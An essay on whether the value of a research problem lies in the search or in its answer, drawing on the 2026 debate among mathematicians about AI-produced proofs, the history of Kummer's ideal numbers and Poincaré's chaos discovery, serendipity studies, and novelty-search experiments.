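# Whether the value of a problem lies in solving it, and what follows when AI does the research

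## What the claim says and why it is disputed now

Many researchers, mathematicians above all, hold that for a good part of research, working on a problem is worth more than having its answer. They argue that the work leads to unplanned discoveries and teaches the people who do it, or that it is worth doing for its own sake. Most people instead take the point of research to be its results, such as a cure, a design or a theorem. Philosophers have long discussed related questions under the names of intrinsic value and achievement. The matter became practical in 2026, when AI systems began to supply answers to problems that people had worked on for decades.

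The claim is much more plausible for some problems than for others. For a patient with a fatal infection that no existing drug treats, nearly all the value lies in the answer, a compound that kills the bacterium and is safe to swallow. The patient recovers just as well whether a chemist finds it after ten years of ingenious work or by luck on the first afternoon. Nobody would ask the patient to wait so that chemists could learn more from the search.

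Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 11 and 17. It has held for every even number that anyone has tried, and number theorists have long expected it to be true. If an oracle told them only that it was true, they would learn little that they did not already believe. They want to know why primes add up in this way, and they have hoped that the search for a proof would force them to find out.

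In both cases, the answer and the search for it can each have value. The search for the drug may turn up a method that helps against other infections. Just learning whether a conjecture is true can also be useful, because mathematicians often prove theorems by assuming an unproved conjecture, and all of those theorems hold if the conjecture is true. Still, the two problems differ greatly, and a claim about the value of solving a problem may fit one and be absurd for the other.

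### Answers, processes and two kinds of value

Here, an answer is a statement of what is true, with or without a certificate that it is correct. The process of solving is the whole search for an answer, including the failed attempts, detours and conversations. A proof falls between the two, because it certifies the answer and also preserves some of the ideas from the search, though it usually leaves out whatever did not work. An AI system that delivers a full proof therefore gives people more than the oracle's "true", and much of the present dispute is about how much more.

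The other distinction is between instrumental and final value. A thing has instrumental value because of what it leads to, and final value when it is good for its own sake. Many philosophers call final value "intrinsic value"; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives "in itself" and "for its own sake" as two expressions for the same idea. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) that this usage treats two separate questions as one: whether a thing is good as an end or as a means, and whether its goodness comes from the thing itself or from some other source.

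Mementos show why the questions differ. Someone may treasure a dead friend's watch for its own sake, so its value is final. But that value comes from the watch's connection with the friend, and an identical watch from a shop would not have it. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a philosophy blog post, uses mementos to make this point. Korsgaard defended the thesis that some final values are not intrinsic, and *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) lists Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill as defenders of the same thesis.

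This distinction matters once AI does research. Suppose a mathematician values solving a problem for its own sake, partly because nobody has solved it before. Being first depends on what everyone else has done, so if an AI company publishes a solution a week earlier, that part of the value is lost, even if every step of the mathematician's own work is the same. If the value lay wholly inside the activity, the company's solution would not affect it.

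### Three readings of the claim

People who say the value of a problem lies in solving it can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

They may mean that the process causes further goods, such as by-products (results, methods or concepts found while looking for something else), trained people and new questions. This instrumental reading is a causal claim, so it can be tested with historical evidence and experiments. Its weakness is that if something easier produces the same goods, nobody has a reason to miss the process. People may also give up a real benefit without much regret. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans recalls going to the library in the 1980s for one book and noticing the books around it, which were sometimes better. Online search ended that, and libraries for a time offered a "look around" feature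 to replace it, but Gans says he never used it.

They may mean, more strongly, that the process is the only way to some good, usually understanding or achievement. Understanding is a grasp of why something holds, which a person shows by explaining it, applying it and extending it. Whether anyone can understand an answer without having searched for it is a question of fact, and the reply can hardly be a flat no, since every mathematics student understands some theorems that other people discovered. An achievement is something difficult that a person brings about by competence and not by luck. Someone who receives an answer has not achieved the finding of it, whatever else they gain. This is not a question of fact to be tested, because the finding is part of the achievement and not a cause of it. The blog post on mementos distinguishes a thing that matters in its own right from a thing that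 contributes value to a larger whole. Finding the answer contributes to the achievement in this second way, so nothing else can replace it as one means might replace another.

Or they may mean that solving is good for its own sake, even if nothing comes of it and nobody understands anything better afterwards. No experiment could settle this final-value reading, and the arguments for it rest on judgments about cases. It is also an uncertain basis for objecting to AI. People still play chess long after computers began beating them, and if playing is good in itself, the existence of a stronger machine does not obviously make it less valuable.

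On any of these readings, the claim is that solving a problem has more value than the answer, which is harder to accept than that solving has some value. For the patient with the infection, it is false on every reading.

### Tao on why mathematicians pose problems

AI systems can now do research-level mathematics on their own. The mathematician Daniel Litt recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that three years ago they could not reliably add two numbers. By September 2026, he writes, they were "autonomously resolving major open questions", and he expects the trend to continue for at least another year. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that people immediately began to ask whether mathematics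 itself was about to be "solved", as many say chess has been.

Terence Tao of UCLA, who in 2006 won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had raised the underlying question in July. He told that month's International Congress of Mathematicians that the field needs to ask philosophical questions about its goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). In September he gave a fuller argument in posts on the social network Mastodon.

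The argument starts from a worry that good open problems are running out. Tao (2026) explains that this can happen even though anyone can invent open problems without limit, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water. For instance, asking for the digit of pi at position 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 is a precise question with no known answer, but mathematicians have no reason to spend time on it because it shows no sign of leading to insights or connecting with other questions. Other problems are so easy, or so far beyond known techniques, that nobody would learn anything from attempting them. Tao thus judges a problem mostly by what working on it will develop in people, and a problem can be good by this standard even if no one has a use for its answer.

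Two days later he turned to the way mathematicians present their work. According to Tao (2026), much of it is play, which surprisingly often leads, very indirectly, to advances in science and engineering. To impress people who expect serious work, including funders, mathematicians instead describe their target as solving a particular problem. He calls this a polite fiction. It did little harm while only humans could reach the target, because they needed the play to get there. An AI system directed straight at the target without expert supervision has no incentive to take "the slow, whimsical path". The problem gets solved, but the "lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed, and new targets located" are lost.

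This is an almost purely instrumental reading, since everything on that list is something the process leads to. But the argument doesn't show that good problems get their value from the search. The digit of pi shows only that an answer isn't worth having merely because nobody has it. If a problem has many connections to other questions, so do its answer and proof, and those might be worth a great deal to people who skipped the search. To tell whether the value comes from the search or from the answer and proof, we need cases in which mathematicians got the proof without the search, and there were very few before 2026.

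### The declaration of 11 September 2026

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, published a joint declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

The medallists start from the view that mathematics is for understanding the basic structures of shapes, numbers and natural phenomena. Famous problems have served as "landmarks and lighthouses" that helped mathematicians judge whether their understanding had improved. A solution was a sure sign of new insights and methods. It also led other mathematicians to discuss and simplify the solution until, ideally, a textbook could present it to students. Decades or centuries later, some of the ideas became tools that everybody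 uses.

They write that the profession's most precious resources are students and ideas. Advisers often suggest a problem mainly to help a student develop skills, and mathematicians pass on ideas through talks, conversations and careful writing. All of this takes time and human contact.

They conclude from these premises that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. A proxy is a stand-in for the thing people care about, as an exam mark is for knowledge of the subject. AI companies that use famous problems as a benchmark are pursuing the proxy, and this is the misalignment of the title. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts in bulk could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also complain that companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or cited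 the earlier work. And they warn that ideas from AI will never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

The declaration's signatories ask mathematicians, companies and society to address the matter urgently. They do not call for a ban or a pause, propose rules for companies, or ask anyone to leave particular problems alone. They do not dispute that the AI solutions are correct, and they accept that AI could speed up genuine understanding. Tao himself regretted that the text had gone through less consultation than the Leiden Declaration, another statement by mathematicians about AI.

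The word "proxy" covers two claims that need different support. The first is that a solved problem no longer shows, as it used to, that somebody has understood something new. That seems hard to deny once a machine can do the solving. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, takes it as a reason to find a better measure. He proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities give novel "motivated explanations" the kind of credit that proofs of open problems have earned. The second claim is that quick solutions leave people understanding less than they otherwise would have. This does not follow from the first, just as an exam mark can stop measuring knowledge without anyone knowing less.

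Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that build such systems, disputes the claim of damage. In the first response published by Proofs and Prompts, he agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that the standards for understanding and proof have shifted before. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the theory of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any single mathematician can fully absorb. He writes that it may take a village of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this need not be a defect. His reply is a good one if enough mathematicians take up that work. Part of the medallists' fear is that they won't, since the mathematicians who digested earlier proofs belonged to a community that had trained and come together through the search for those proofs.

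### Why Gowers did not sign

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, did not sign the declaration, though he agreed with much of it. But his own best evidence supports the medallists. At about 11 he heard of Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes. He tried to prove a small piece of it, that the difference between successive cubes is never itself a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences of those are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He tried other powers and found the general rule that taking differences *n* times turns the sequence of *n*th powers into a constant sequence of *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, so 6 for cubes). This brought him no closer to proving Fermat's Last Theorem. However, Gowers (2026) reports in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*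 that when he later met difference sequences in lessons, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

This is a single memory from half a century ago, and Gowers warns that he has partly reconstructed it. It also partly counters the worry about scarce problems. Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but the boy didn't know that and still learned from the attempt, so at least this benefit did not depend on the problem being open.

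His main reason for not signing is that he does not fully accept that solving is a proxy. His essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, written a quarter of a century ago, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems mainly in order to understand to those who seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along this spectrum, and he did not want to tell a large fraction of them, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He also feared that the community might become bitterly divided, and preferred to set out his own view in a blog post. He does not doubt that there is a crisis. He suspects that most signatories worry less about what individual mathematicians understand than about what the community understands together.

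In Korsgaard's terms, the medallists treat solving as a means, and Gowers replies that for many mathematicians it is an end. This need not make him more relaxed about AI, because wanting to solve a problem is different from wanting it solved. Gowers likens his own attitude to that of Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and did not sign either. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, and he too worries that the field is in jeopardy. A mathematician can still hope to gain understanding from an AI's proof, but cannot be the first to solve a problem that the AI has already solved.

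Gowers has experienced a version of this in his own work. His group in Cambridge has been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people find proofs. Large language models now prove such theorems without any of the group's insights, and Gowers writes that this removed one of the main motivations for the project. He still thinks it is interesting and valuable to understand how people find proofs, and he has not learned this from the language models' success.

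## Discoveries made while looking for something else

As a boy, Gowers tried to prove a small case of Fermat's Last Theorem and learned something about difference sequences instead. Mathematicians tell a similar story about the theorem itself, in which its greatest benefit was the algebra people invented while failing to prove it. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book sometime after 1630, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994.

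Work on one problem can produce a discovery that is useful in others when a method that works in familiar cases fails in a harder one. Somebody has to invent a new concept to repair the method. If the method fails in the same way on other problems, the concept helps there too, and people keep using it long after they have lost interest in the original problem.

### Lamé's proof and the failure of unique factorization

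On 1 March 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy that he thought he could prove Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent. The historian Leo Corry (2007) describes the failed attempt in *On the History of Fermat's Last Theorem*. Lamé relied on a familiar property of whole numbers, that each one above 1 factors into primes in only one way, apart from the order. It follows that if two positive whole numbers share no prime factor and their product is a square, each of them is a square. For example, 4 × 9 = 36 is a square, and so are 4 and 9. The same holds for cubes and higher powers.

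To use this on Fermat's equation, Lamé took an odd exponent *n* and broke the left side into *n* factors:

*x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = (*x* + *y*)(*x* + *ry*)(*x* + *r*²*y*) … (*x* + *r*ⁿ⁻¹*y*)

Here *r* is a complex number, other than 1, whose *n*th power is 1. If the left side equals *z*ⁿ, the product of the factors on the right is an *n*th power. Lamé wanted to conclude that each factor is also an *n*th power once any common divisor is removed. He hoped to use this to construct a smaller solution of the same kind, then a still smaller one, and so on. Positive whole numbers cannot decrease forever, so there could be no solution.

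Lamé had assumed that these factors, which are not whole numbers, also factor into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do. Joseph Liouville, who had suggested the factorization to him, had doubts about the argument. On 24 May Liouville read out a letter from Ernst Kummer in Germany, who had shown in an 1844 article that the assumption can be false. It first fails at the prime exponent 23, according to MathPages' *Kummer's Objection*.

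Calculations with exponent 23 are unwieldy, but the same failure occurs in a much simpler system, the numbers *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. In this system

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

The second product equals 1 − (−5), which is 6. To check that none of the four factors breaks up further, we give each number *a* + *b*√−5 the size *a*² + 5*b*². Multiplying two numbers multiplies their sizes, and the only numbers of size 1 are 1 and −1. The sizes of 2 and 3 are 4 and 9, and the other two factors both have size 6. To break up any of the four, we would need a number of size 2 or 3, but no number has either size, because the possible sizes begin 0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 9. Thus 6 has two quite different factorizations.

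### How ideals restore it

Kummer's remedy is easier to see with ordinary numbers. Suppose someone knows only the numbers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 and so on, which leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. They cannot factor 9, 21 or 49, because 3 and 7 are not on the list. But 9 × 49 and 21 × 21 both equal 441, so 441 has two different factorizations. Anyone who knows about 3 and 7 can see that both products are 3 × 3 × 7 × 7.

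Kummer treated his number system as if some of its factors were missing. He could not write these factors down, but he found exact rules for when one of them would divide a given number, which was enough to calculate with them. He called them ideal complex numbers. Richard Dedekind later replaced each missing factor with the set of all the numbers it would divide, which is known as an ideal.

Three ideals are enough to restore unique factorization for 6. Let *P* be the set of all *a* + *b*√−5 in which *a* and *b* are both even or both odd, *Q* the set in which *a* − *b* is a multiple of 3, and *R* the set in which *a* + *b* is a multiple of 3. The product of two ideals consists of all sums of terms *xy*, where *x* is in the first ideal and *y* is in the second.

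Take *P* × *P*. Any two members of *P* multiply to a multiple of 2. The number 2 itself also appears, because 2 × 2 = 4 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) = 6 are both products of members of *P*, and their difference is 2. So *P* × *P* consists of exactly the multiples of 2. Similar checks show that *Q* × *R* gives the multiples of 3, *P* × *Q* the multiples of 1 + √−5, and *P* × *R* the multiples of 1 − √−5. The two factorizations of 6 therefore become

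(*P* × *P*) × (*Q* × *R*) and (*P* × *Q*) × (*P* × *R*),

which are the same four factors in a different grouping.

This repair let Kummer rescue Lamé's argument for many exponents. A system's class number measures how badly unique factorization fails in it, and is 1 when factorization is unique and 2 for the numbers *a* + *b*√−5. For a prime exponent *p*, Kummer showed that each of Lamé's factors corresponds to the *p*th power of an ideal. If *p* does not divide the class number, that ideal consists of the multiples of a single actual number, and Lamé's step works. Such primes are called regular, and the only irregular primes below 164 are 37, 59, 67, 101, 103, 131, 149 and 157. Kummer dealt with 37, 59 and 67 separately and so proved the theorem for every exponent under 100, though later mathematicians had to correct some of his arguments.

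Very few people continued Kummer's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Dedekind and Leopold Kronecker developed his ideal numbers for other purposes, and Corry traces algebraic number theory and much of modern commutative algebra to their work. Wiles later proved the theorem by another route, through a conjecture about elliptic curves. Ideal numbers did remain useful after the theorem was proved, but the historical record does not support the usual account of where they came from.

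### What Kummer was looking for

Historians, including Harold Edwards, now believe that the usual story of how Kummer came to invent ideal numbers is false, according to the mathematician Franz Lemmermeyer's *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers*. In that story, which MacTutor's *Ernst Kummer and the Introduction of Ideal Numbers* still repeats, Kummer showed his colleague Dirichlet a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1843, Dirichlet found a mistake, and Kummer invented ideal numbers to fix it. Lemmermeyer writes that the story probably began with a memorial speech by Kurt Hensel. Kummer did make a mistake in his first article on numbers built from roots of 1, where he stated a result that implied unique factorization. But the article was about how certain primes factor in these number systems and had nothing to do with Fermat's Last Theorem.

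Kummer was mainly interested in reciprocity laws. The simplest of them, for odd primes *p* and *q*, relates whether some square leaves the same remainder as *p* on division by *q* to whether some square leaves the same remainder as *q* on division by *p*. Gauss gave eight proofs of this law, hoping to find one that would extend to cubes and higher powers. Kummer regarded the extension as the central task of number theory and Fermat's Last Theorem as a curiosity. Between 1844 and 1859 he published a long series of papers on higher reciprocity, but only two fairly short articles applying ideal numbers to Fermat's theorem. Lemmermeyer adds that the key technique came from Carl Jacobi's lectures of 1836–37, which Kummer had apparently studied carefully.

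Kummer had been working with ideal numbers for about two years when he told Kronecker, on 2 April 1847, that he had only just taken up "this old equation again" and that his proof of Fermat's theorem for a class of exponents was three days old. This suggests that the theorem was not his main motivation for developing ideal numbers. Kronecker, who had been Kummer's pupil and became his closest friend, nevertheless wrote that it was. Lemmermeyer does not dismiss this account, and thinks Kummer probably looked at the problem from time to time.

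The correction leaves the general mechanism intact, since Kummer did invent a concept to get past an obstacle. But he was working on a question he thought central, and his partial proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was the by-product. The case is therefore poor evidence that an isolated puzzle can be worth more than its answer. It fits better with Gauss's view of the theorem. He told a friend in 1816 that it had little interest for him as an isolated statement, because he could easily make up many others that nobody could prove or disprove. He expected it to be proved one day as a minor corollary of a broader theory. Wiles did eventually prove it as a corollary, though of a theory that Gauss could not have had in mind.

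David Hilbert helped to spread the older story when he told the 1900 congress in Paris that Fermat's problem had led Kummer to ideal numbers. According to a well-known anecdote, when people asked Hilbert why he did not prove the theorem and collect the prize for it, he replied, "Why should I kill the goose that lays the golden egg?" This wording comes from Constance Reid's biography, as quoted in Goodreads' *Hilbert Quotes*. According to Corry, the remark always appears as hearsay and in varying forms. Hilbert's former student Walther Lietzmann included it in the 1965 edition of a booklet, but not in the first edition of 1912. MacTutor's *Quotations David Hilbert* takes a different answer to the same question from a 1951 book by E. T. Bell: Hilbert would have needed three years of study first, and could not spare them for a probable failure.

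Even if Hilbert made the joke, the eggs were probably not mathematical ideas. The industrialist Paul Wolfskehl had left 100,000 marks for a proof of the theorem, and Hilbert's committee used the interest to bring eminent speakers to Göttingen. Rowe (2018) connects the joke with these lectures. Henri Poincaré gave the first in 1909 (Walter, *Poincaré-Week in Göttingen, in Light of the Hilbert-Poincaré Correspondence of 1908–1909*), and Niels Bohr lectured there on the structure of the atom in 1922. The joke shows that an unsolved problem can help raise money, but not that it generates new mathematics.

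### Poincaré's error

Poincaré's own work provides a clearer example of a by-product. In 1885 the journal *Acta Mathematica* announced a prize competition in honour of King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway. One of the problems was to find an infinite series giving the positions of any number of bodies moving under one another's gravity. Poincaré studied a simplified case with three bodies, one of them too light to affect the other two. He did not find the series, but he thought he had proved that the motion was stable in a certain sense, and he won the prize in January 1889.

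While preparing the memoir for the printer, a young mathematician named Edvard Phragmén asked Poincaré to clarify some passages. While rechecking his work, Poincaré found a serious error elsewhere. Some motions of the light body approach a repeating orbit as time goes forward, and others approach it as time runs backward. In a suitable diagram each family forms a curve, and Poincaré had assumed that the two curves join into one, which would confine the other motions. He now saw that the curves can cross, and that if they cross once they must cross infinitely often, forming a tangle so intricate that he declined to draw it. Near the tangle, two motions that start almost identically can end up completely different. This was the first mathematical description of what we now call chaotic motion. The journal had to recall the copies already sent out, and Poincaré paid for the reprinting, which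 cost him more than he had won.

Karl Sundman answered the question for three bodies in 1912 by finding a series of the required kind. The series converges so slowly that nobody can use it to predict a planet's position, and few people outside the subject have heard of it. The tangle, which was a by-product, also lay mostly unused for some decades, but after George Birkhoff and Stephen Smale took it up, it became basic to the study of many things, from asteroid orbits to weather. So for this problem the search was worth much more than the answer. The discovery depended on an expert making an interesting mistake and an editor reading him closely enough to prompt him to check his work.

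### How often it happens

Two stories are weak evidence of how common by-products are. For *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) spent six months in the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton, who had gathered examples of serendipity (unexpected and beneficial discoveries) since the 1940s. Yaqub built a database of 118 cases and sorted them by what the researchers were looking for and what they found.

Some researchers were looking for one thing and found another, which Yaqub calls Walpolian serendipity, after Horace Walpole, who coined the word "serendipity". In 1897 Eduard Buchner wanted to extract proteins from bacteria for immunization, and discovered that yeast extract without living cells still ferments sugar. In Mertonian serendipity, researchers find what they were looking for, but by an accidental route. Charles Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat before he let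 a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. In the other two types, the search has no definite target. Wilhelm Röntgen was repeating another physicist's experiments when he noticed X-rays, which met an immediate need. This type is called Bushian, after the science administrator Vannevar Bush. A Stephanian discovery, named after the economist Paula Stephan, answers a question that nobody has asked yet.

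Vulcanized rubber solved the problem Goodyear was working on, so although it is often cited as a lucky discovery, it should not be counted as a by-product or as evidence that the search for a solution is worth more than the solution. Yaqub was not trying to measure how often lucky discoveries happen and required only that the anecdotes be plausible. Merton himself thought that many of them were exaggerated or apocryphal.

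The psychologist Kevin Dunbar avoided the problem of selective memory by attending laboratory meetings. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analyses 12 meetings in three leading molecular biology laboratories at one American university. The scientists discussed 165 experiments with 417 results, and 223 of the results, just over half, contradicted their predictions. At first they blamed the method, for instance a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of the 223, and reconsidered the theory for only 27. They later followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 of those occurred again. They offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of the 84.

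Surprises are thus routine in this kind of work, but only about one result in eight both surprised the scientists repeatedly and led them to rethink the theory. Most of those changes to the theory presumably concerned the question under study, so they would not count as by-products. Dunbar told Times Higher Education that there is some truth in the idea of accidental discovery, but also a large myth around it.

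Studies of research funding can use much bigger samples. In a report on medical research, Bhaven Sampat and Yaqub treat serendipity as "a hypothesis, not a fact". According to Jotwell, Sampat tests it by checking whether research funded to fight one disease proves useful against another. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this test to 90,962 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH labels each grant with categories such as diseases and research areas. The researchers trained a program on the grants' abstracts to assign the same categories to papers, then used it on about 1.25 million pairs of a grant and a resulting paper.

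In 70% of the pairs, the paper had at least one category that the grant lacked. The figure fell to 58% when the researchers grouped similar categories together, since some are nearly synonyms. Only 13% of papers had no category in common with their grant. Aslan and colleagues point out that these results give some support to both sides of an old argument, because research often contributes to other fields but also usually produces something in the field the funder intended.

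Still, a paper with an extra label is far from a discovery like ideal numbers. The program compares only the texts, so a diabetes project that leads to a paper on diabetes and obesity would count as a spillover even if the scientists had planned it from the start. Patents are closer to actual uses. Aslan and colleagues cite an estimate by Pierre Azoulay's team that over half of the private-sector patents resulting from NIH funding were outside the disease area the money was for. Spillover also happens when trainees on NIH grants take what they have learned, and the collaborators they have met, into research on other questions, according to Ohio State News' *Federal research funding has positive ripple effects*.

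### Novelty search

None of these studies shows whether people would find more if they stopped aiming at a target. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley built an early model that could test this directly. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes the next generation from slightly altered copies of the best. Their candidates were small neural networks, each of which steered a simulated robot through a maze for a fixed time.

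The obvious way to score a robot is by how close it ends up to the goal. In a maze this can be misleading, because a dead end may lie just behind a wall from the goal, while the true route starts by going the other way. An algorithm that rewards closeness fills up with robots stuck in the dead end. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new. They defined the novelty of a robot *x* as its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

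ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* robots whose final positions were closest to that of *x*, and dist is the distance between two final positions. These robots come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were highly novel at the time. Once several robots have ended in a corner, another that ends there gets a low novelty score, so the population spreads out. The program checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only so that it can stop.

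On a moderately deceptive maze, novelty search and goal-directed search both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-directed search about 56,000. On a harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and goal-directed search in 3. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so guiding the search by the goal was no better than not guiding it. Lehman and Stanley conclude more generally in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious an objective is, the less people learn from measuring their distance to it.

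When they removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for goal-directed search. A robot can stop in endless new places outside a maze without learning anything about getting through it. The designers had also chosen to measure novelty by a robot's final position, which was sensible because they knew the task was to reach a place. Research has few limits like the maze's outer walls. A mathematician who valued only novelty could spend a career computing remote digits of pi, so someone still has to judge which new things are interesting.

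Later work has supported the main result in closed mazes. *Surprise search* rewards behaviour that differs from what the program would predict from recent generations. On the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it succeeded in 67 of 100 runs, novelty search in 48, and goal-directed search in none. Similar evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they like. When experimenters set some of these pictures as targets for the same algorithm, it failed to find them again. The visitors had reached them through intermediate pictures that looked nothing like the final ones.

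Lehman and Stanley judged both methods by whether a robot reached the goal. Their experiments show that a direct approach can be a bad way to get an answer, which matters a great deal to someone who wants the answer. They don't show that exploring is better than having goals, as people sometimes claim, or that the things found along the way are worth more than the answer. And since the explorers in the mazes were programs, the experiments give no reason to think that people must do the exploring.

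### Whether by-products justify the search

A sceptic can accept all of these cases and still deny that they are a reason to search. People remember Fermat's Last Theorem partly because of the algebra they associate with it, and they have forgotten many unproductive problems. Even the work on Fermat looks much less productive when all of it is counted. Leonard Dickson's history of number theory lists about 240 publications on the theorem after Kummer, and Corry reports that most are one to three pages long and use simple mathematics. More than 1,000 false proofs appeared between 1908 and 1912, after the Wolfskehl prize was announced, and the typical mistake was trivial. If struggling with a hard problem were enough to produce new concepts, many should have appeared in those years.

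One reply is that by-products need not be common to be worth having. If one search in a thousand leads to something like ideal numbers, it may justify the rest, much as the profit from one successful drug covers the losses on many failures. This is reasonable, but it implies that a typical problem has little value and that the searchers' expertise is very important. Corry also admits a gap in the evidence, which may hide some benefits of searching. Serious mathematicians may have worked hard on Fermat's Last Theorem and published nothing because they got nowhere, and we cannot tell what they learned.

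The by-products might also have been found anyway. Even if someone had given Kummer a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1843, ideal numbers would almost certainly have been found, because he would still have needed unique factorization for the reciprocity laws. Several others were close to the same obstacle. Lemmermeyer argues that Jacobi, Dirichlet and Eisenstein all knew that unique factorization could fail, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy had independently found many of the results in Jacobi's lectures. Someone else would probably have discovered chaotic motion before long too, since Jacques Hadamard described a different example in 1898.

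I think this is a strong objection to the claim that any particular problem must stay open.

The objection that a discovery did not depend on a particular problem is much weaker against the claim that people should keep searching at all, because it always relies on some other search. Kummer did not need Fermat's Last Theorem to arrive at ideal numbers because he was also working on reciprocity laws. If he had been given the answers to both problems, he would have had less reason to invent ideal numbers, unless the proofs already contained them.

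The remaining objection is that if we want new concepts, it might be cheaper to pay people to develop them directly than to pay them to attack a famous problem and hope. Hilbert thought this would rarely work. According to MacTutor's *Quotes by and about David Hilbert*, he told the Paris congress that someone who looks for methods without a definite problem in mind "seeks for the most part in vain". Nobody in 1840 could have offered a grant for ideal numbers, because describing them was most of the work of inventing them. People working on a definite problem can also find out when their current ideas are inadequate, as Lamé did from Liouville's doubts.

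The NIH figures support a modest version of Hilbert's view. Aslan and colleagues found that grants answering a targeted call for proposals were about four percentage points more likely than others to lead to papers with an unexpected category. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports that 35% of disease-oriented grants led to patents, against 30% of other grants. So a definite target does not seem to prevent by-products, and the figures count against the claim that only undirected research produces them. But neither comparison shows what the money would have achieved if the NIH had spent it on the by-products directly.

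Funding a by-product directly makes most sense once it exists and people can see its uses. Dedekind and Kronecker developed Kummer's ideas without needing Fermat's Last Theorem as a reason, and they got much further with them than the people who kept working on the theorem.

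## What people have learned from solutions found by AI

In 2026, some time before the full proof, Anthropic asked its AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number as its input and is closely tied to the distribution of the primes. It says that, apart from some zeros that are easy to find, the function equals zero only on the critical line, where the real part of the input is exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on this line. All 650 ideas from Claude's first round failed, but the search led Claude to raise that figure to 67.2%. Anthropic calls this an "unintended byproduct" of the original request.

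By-products come only from searching for a solution, but an AI can do the searching. AI may even add searches that nobody would otherwise have made. According to Scientific American, most serious mathematicians would never try to make progress on the Riemann hypothesis, because they would expect to waste their time.

People still had a part in it. Claude at first doubted its own finding, and it reached the final result only after some encouraging prompts from staff. Someone also had to decide that 67.2% was worth writing up even though the method cannot reach 100%. If this by-product had stayed in the company's logs, it would have been no use to anyone outside.

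An AI company that has solved a problem can release the answer, an argument that people can read, and a record of what the system tried. In Kummer's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, the answer was that the theorem holds for every exponent under 100. The argument also contained ideal numbers. To learn why the obvious approach fails, someone would have needed the record, which included Lamé's mistake. A formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step, is harder to classify. It contains a complete argument, but often in so much code that people get little from it except certainty that the result is true.

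A readable argument can give many ideas to people who had no part in finding it. Roger Apéry proved in 1978 that the sum of the reciprocals of the cubes, 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …, cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. The number theorist Frank Calegari was not much interested in that conclusion, but he writes in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026) that the proof has inspired him for over 30 years, because it hints at a connection between two areas that nobody has fully explained.

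### Proof scarcity and proof abundance

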